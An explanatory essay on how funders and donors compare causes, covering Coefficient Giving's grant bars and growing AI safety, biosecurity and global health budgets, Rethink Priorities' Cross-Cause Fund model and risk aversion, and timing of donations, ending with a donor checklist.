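Funders can compare two risks in the same way. Suppose one catastrophe has a 10% probability and already attracts $1 billion a year, while another, equally bad, has a 2% probability and attracts $50 million. If the good done by the next dollar is proportional to the probability and inversely proportional to existing funding, a dollar does four times as much good when spent on the less likely catastrophe. That advantage shrinks as funding for the less likely catastrophe grows, and disappears at $200 million a year.

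Coefficient Giving applies this idea by setting a "bar", the least good a grant has to do per dollar. In July 2026 it halved its bar for global health, from saving a year of healthy life for every $50 to saving one for every $100. By its own conversion, the new bar is about 4.5 times GiveWell's benchmark, while GiveWell was still turning down anything below 6 times. Moving money from Coefficient Giving's weakest health grants to GiveWell's would therefore have done about a third more good, which is a large part of why it sent GiveWell more.

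A lower bar also strengthens the case for work on catastrophes, because it lowers *B* in the break-even rule. If the best alternative now does half as much good per dollar, a programme against a catastrophe has to remove only half as much risk to be the better choice.

Comparing uses of the next dollar can overlook groups that nobody has started yet. Berger writes that many of the organisation's best grants went to groups that didn't exist until its staff found a founder or more or less started the group themselves. A funder who only ranked incoming proposals would have missed them. A shortage of people to start new groups can make a field look as if it has no good uses left for money.

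### How much they spend

Coefficient Giving's spending on catastrophic risks has grown very quickly.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | $168 million | $351 million | On track for over $1 billion |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million by September |

The AI figures cover technical research, security and training people for the field. In March 2026, Berger warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, but in August alone the funder committed $352 million, more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research.

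Spending on global health has grown too. In December 2025 Coefficient Giving set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026, and in July it raised this to $1 billion. GiveWell had committed $418 million in grants in all of 2025, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). So Coefficient Giving is now putting about as much into AI safety as into the health programmes with the strongest evidence.

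These commitments come from a single funder, and some of the money will take years to spend. Companies, governments and other donors also fund this work. But the commitments are large enough to compare with the economists' recommendations. Spending 1% of US GDP a year, the level in the simple version of Jones's calculation, would cost about $280 billion. Coefficient Giving's AI budget for 2026 is less than 0.5% of that.

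Shulman and Thornley's programme leads to a very different answer. It allowed at most $10 billion for AI over ten years, or $1 billion a year, and Coefficient Giving's 2026 commitments alone will exceed that annual figure. Its biological part would cost about $30 billion a year, some 200 times what Coefficient Giving had committed to biosecurity by September. Governments already spend a lot on public health, so the real gap is smaller, but on these figures biosecurity is much further from its recommended funding level than AI safety is.

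The two calculations therefore give opposite answers about whether AI safety needs more money. Neither estimates what the next million dollars would achieve with the people and projects available now.

### A model for comparing causes

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has tried to make all of these judgements explicit. In May 2026 Rethink Priorities (2026) launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which divides donations among funds for global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks according to a model. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes how the model works:

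1. Researchers simulate the results of giving to each fund thousands or millions of times. The results are in the fund's own units, such as years of human life or years of suffering that chickens are spared.
2. They define several worldviews. Each one has weights for people and animals, an attitude to risk, and a rule for how much to count effects in six periods, from the next five years to more than 500 years away.
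3. They score every fund under every worldview.
4. They combine the scores by six different methods, because philosophers don't agree on one, and divide an assumed budget of $200 million in steps of $2 million. Each step makes the fund that receives it a little less attractive for the next.

The result is a percentage for each fund. Webster reported in *Cross-Cause Fund* that the first round gave away more than $700,000 using these percentages. Diminishing returns are a weak reason to spread a sum that small, so the main reason to split it is moral uncertainty.

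Attitudes to risk can change the ranking. One of the model's sceptical profiles gives less weight to the best 2.5% of a fund's simulated results. Suppose a fund achieves nothing in 99 simulations out of 100 and saves 100,000 lives in the other, for an average of 1,000. If the profile halves the weight of that result, the fund's score falls to 500, and a fund that reliably saves 600 lives then ranks above it. Rethink Priorities says the 2.5% is a judgement call and that a different threshold would have produced different results.

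An earlier study, Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, examined this more closely by modelling two hypothetical projects to reduce existential risk. The riskier project had a higher expected value than the safer one, but it was less likely to have any effect and more likely to do harm.

For a donor who cares only about expected value, the answer depended on how long the benefits last. If they last 10,000 to 100,000 years, the projects were between 5 and about 100 times as good as the next-best option. If they last 100 to 1,000 years, the projects were only about as good as campaigns to get hens out of cages. An extra dislike of the worst outcomes for the world didn't weaken the case for the long-lasting projects. Two other attitudes did:

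| What the donor dislikes | Riskier project | Safer project |
|---|---|---|
| Having no effect on the risk, or raising it | Much less attractive, and worse than nothing if the dislike is strong | Still good if it is likely to work and unlikely to backfire |
| Spending money that doesn't actually prevent a catastrophe | Worse than nothing even if the dislike is slight | Still good if the dislike is slight, but not if it is moderate |

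These donors give extra weight to the cases where a project does harm, so they can judge it worse than doing nothing even when its expected value is positive.

The dislike doesn't have to be extreme. If the choice is between saving 10 people for certain and taking a chance of saving 1,000, expected value favours the gamble once the chance is above 1%. In one of the study's models, a person who would take the gamble only if the chance were at least 3% shouldn't give to any of the existential-risk projects. Plenty of people would probably want 3%, and their disagreement with Coefficient Giving about existential risk has little to do with the probability of catastrophe.

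Rethink Priorities acknowledges weaknesses in its current model. Nobody knows how to divide the total risk of extinction among AI, pandemics and nuclear war, and small changes in those shares change where a lot of money goes. The model also treats every fund as less effective as it grows, without distinguishing projects that become less likely to work from those that become more likely to backfire. The arithmetic in the last section suggests that this difference matters a great deal for projects with a small chance of success.

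In the comments on the launch, NickLaing complained that the team's past work leaned towards animals and catastrophic risks, and that a model with so many subjective inputs would probably lean the same way. Marcus Davis of Rethink Priorities replied that no organisation in effective altruism is unbiased on this question, and that publishing the inputs lets critics show which are wrong. Both points seem right, because publishing a model makes its biases easier to find, but someone still has to look for them.

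### One person's donation

An individual with $10,000 to give can't simulate every fund a million times. Some donors instead write down how confident they are in each step of their reasoning. This shows critics which steps they disagree with, but confidence levels alone aren't enough to decide where to give.

Suppose a donor worried about AI is choosing between funding technical research, which has a value of 1, and funding a campaign for regulation. The donor is 60% confident that the campaign is better, in which case it is worth 3. If the donor is wrong, the campaign might anger politicians and set back regulation, giving it a value of −3. Its expected value is then 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 3 = 0.6, so the donor should fund the research. If the campaign would be useless rather than harmful in the bad case, its expected value is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, and the donor should fund the campaign.

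The donor may also wonder whether $10,000 can matter when a problem might cost billions to solve. That depends on how uncertain the cost is. Suppose the solution is equally likely to cost any amount up to $100 billion, and other people will spend $1 billion. The donor's gift then has a 1 in 10 million chance of bringing the total up to the amount needed. If solving the problem would remove a 1% risk of killing everyone, that chance is worth 8 expected lives, compared with 2 from the charity. But if the donor were certain that the solution would cost at least $50 billion, the same gift would have no chance of completing the funding. So people who think a problem is probably too expensive to solve can still have a reason to give, as long as they aren't sure.

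If Coefficient Giving would have paid for the research anyway, the donor's $10,000 frees $10,000 for whatever Coefficient Giving funds next, and the gift is worth only as much as that other grant. An individual donor can avoid this by looking for groups that large foundations can't or won't support, though some of those groups will lack support for good reasons.

### Giving now or later

A donor can also invest the money and give more later. Suppose $1 million would save 200 lives today, at $5,000 each. Invested for two years at 7%, it grows to about $1.145 million, which would save 229 lives if the cost per life stayed the same. If that cost rose above about $5,725, giving immediately would have saved more lives.

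Coefficient Giving expects other donors to bring much more money to global health soon and take the cheapest opportunities, so it wants to fund those now. It also wants charities to hire staff and make plans early enough to use the later money well. For AI safety, it says that money received today is worth more than money received in two years. Bouchard, by contrast, bet that the same money would achieve vastly more once people knew how AGI would work.

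AI is another reason to spend on health sooner. If it goes well, it could make the whole world much richer, and poor countries would need less help. If it goes very badly, there may be nobody left to help.

The risk in this plan is that the later money never comes. Coefficient Giving reported that the assets of Good Ventures had grown by roughly 50% between the end of 2023 and December 2025. By July 2026, Coefficient Giving was basing its plans on the value of "some extremely volatile assets". It didn't name them, but Berger had written in March that the AI boom seemed about to produce a surge of philanthropy. Berger also noted that expecting AI progress to continue because it has continued so far is the kind of thinking that can drive bubbles.

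Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) describes the future money as the product of three uncertain numbers: what the assets will be worth, what share of them will go to philanthropy soon, and what share of that will go to global health. For example, if the assets are worth $100 billion, 20% goes to philanthropy and 10% of that goes to global health, global health gets $2 billion. If the assets lost half their value and the share going to philanthropy also halved, it would get only $500 million. Coefficient Giving thinks the money is as likely to be much more than it expects as to be little or nothing. If little arrives, a charity that has doubled its staff in the meantime might have to dismiss the new employees.

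Wealth that depends on AI companies suits some causes better than others. If AI advances quickly, the shares will probably rise just when AI safety most needs money, and if AI stalls, the donor loses money but the danger is less urgent. For global health, the same wealth is a concentrated bet, because malaria is just as deadly when AI shares fall. Donors who own such shares could also lose money by funding work that slows AI down, which gives them a financial reason to prefer some kinds of safety work to others, though it doesn't mean their judgement is bad.

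### A checklist for donors

These practices suggest some questions to ask before giving. The ones marked "inferred" follow from the arguments above, and none of these funders states them as policy.

- What would the next dollar achieve here, and what would it achieve in the best alternative?
- If the project went badly wrong, how much damage could it do?
- How likely is that damage? Is the estimate as careful as the estimate of success? (Inferred)
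- What result does the donor expect, and when will somebody check it?
- Would the choice change under a different attitude to risk? If so, does the donor really hold the attitude that decides it?
- Would another funder pay if the donor didn't?
- Would the grant still be worth making if the later money it depends on never came? (Inferred)
- If the donor decides to wait, what are they waiting to learn, and on what date will they decide? (Inferred)
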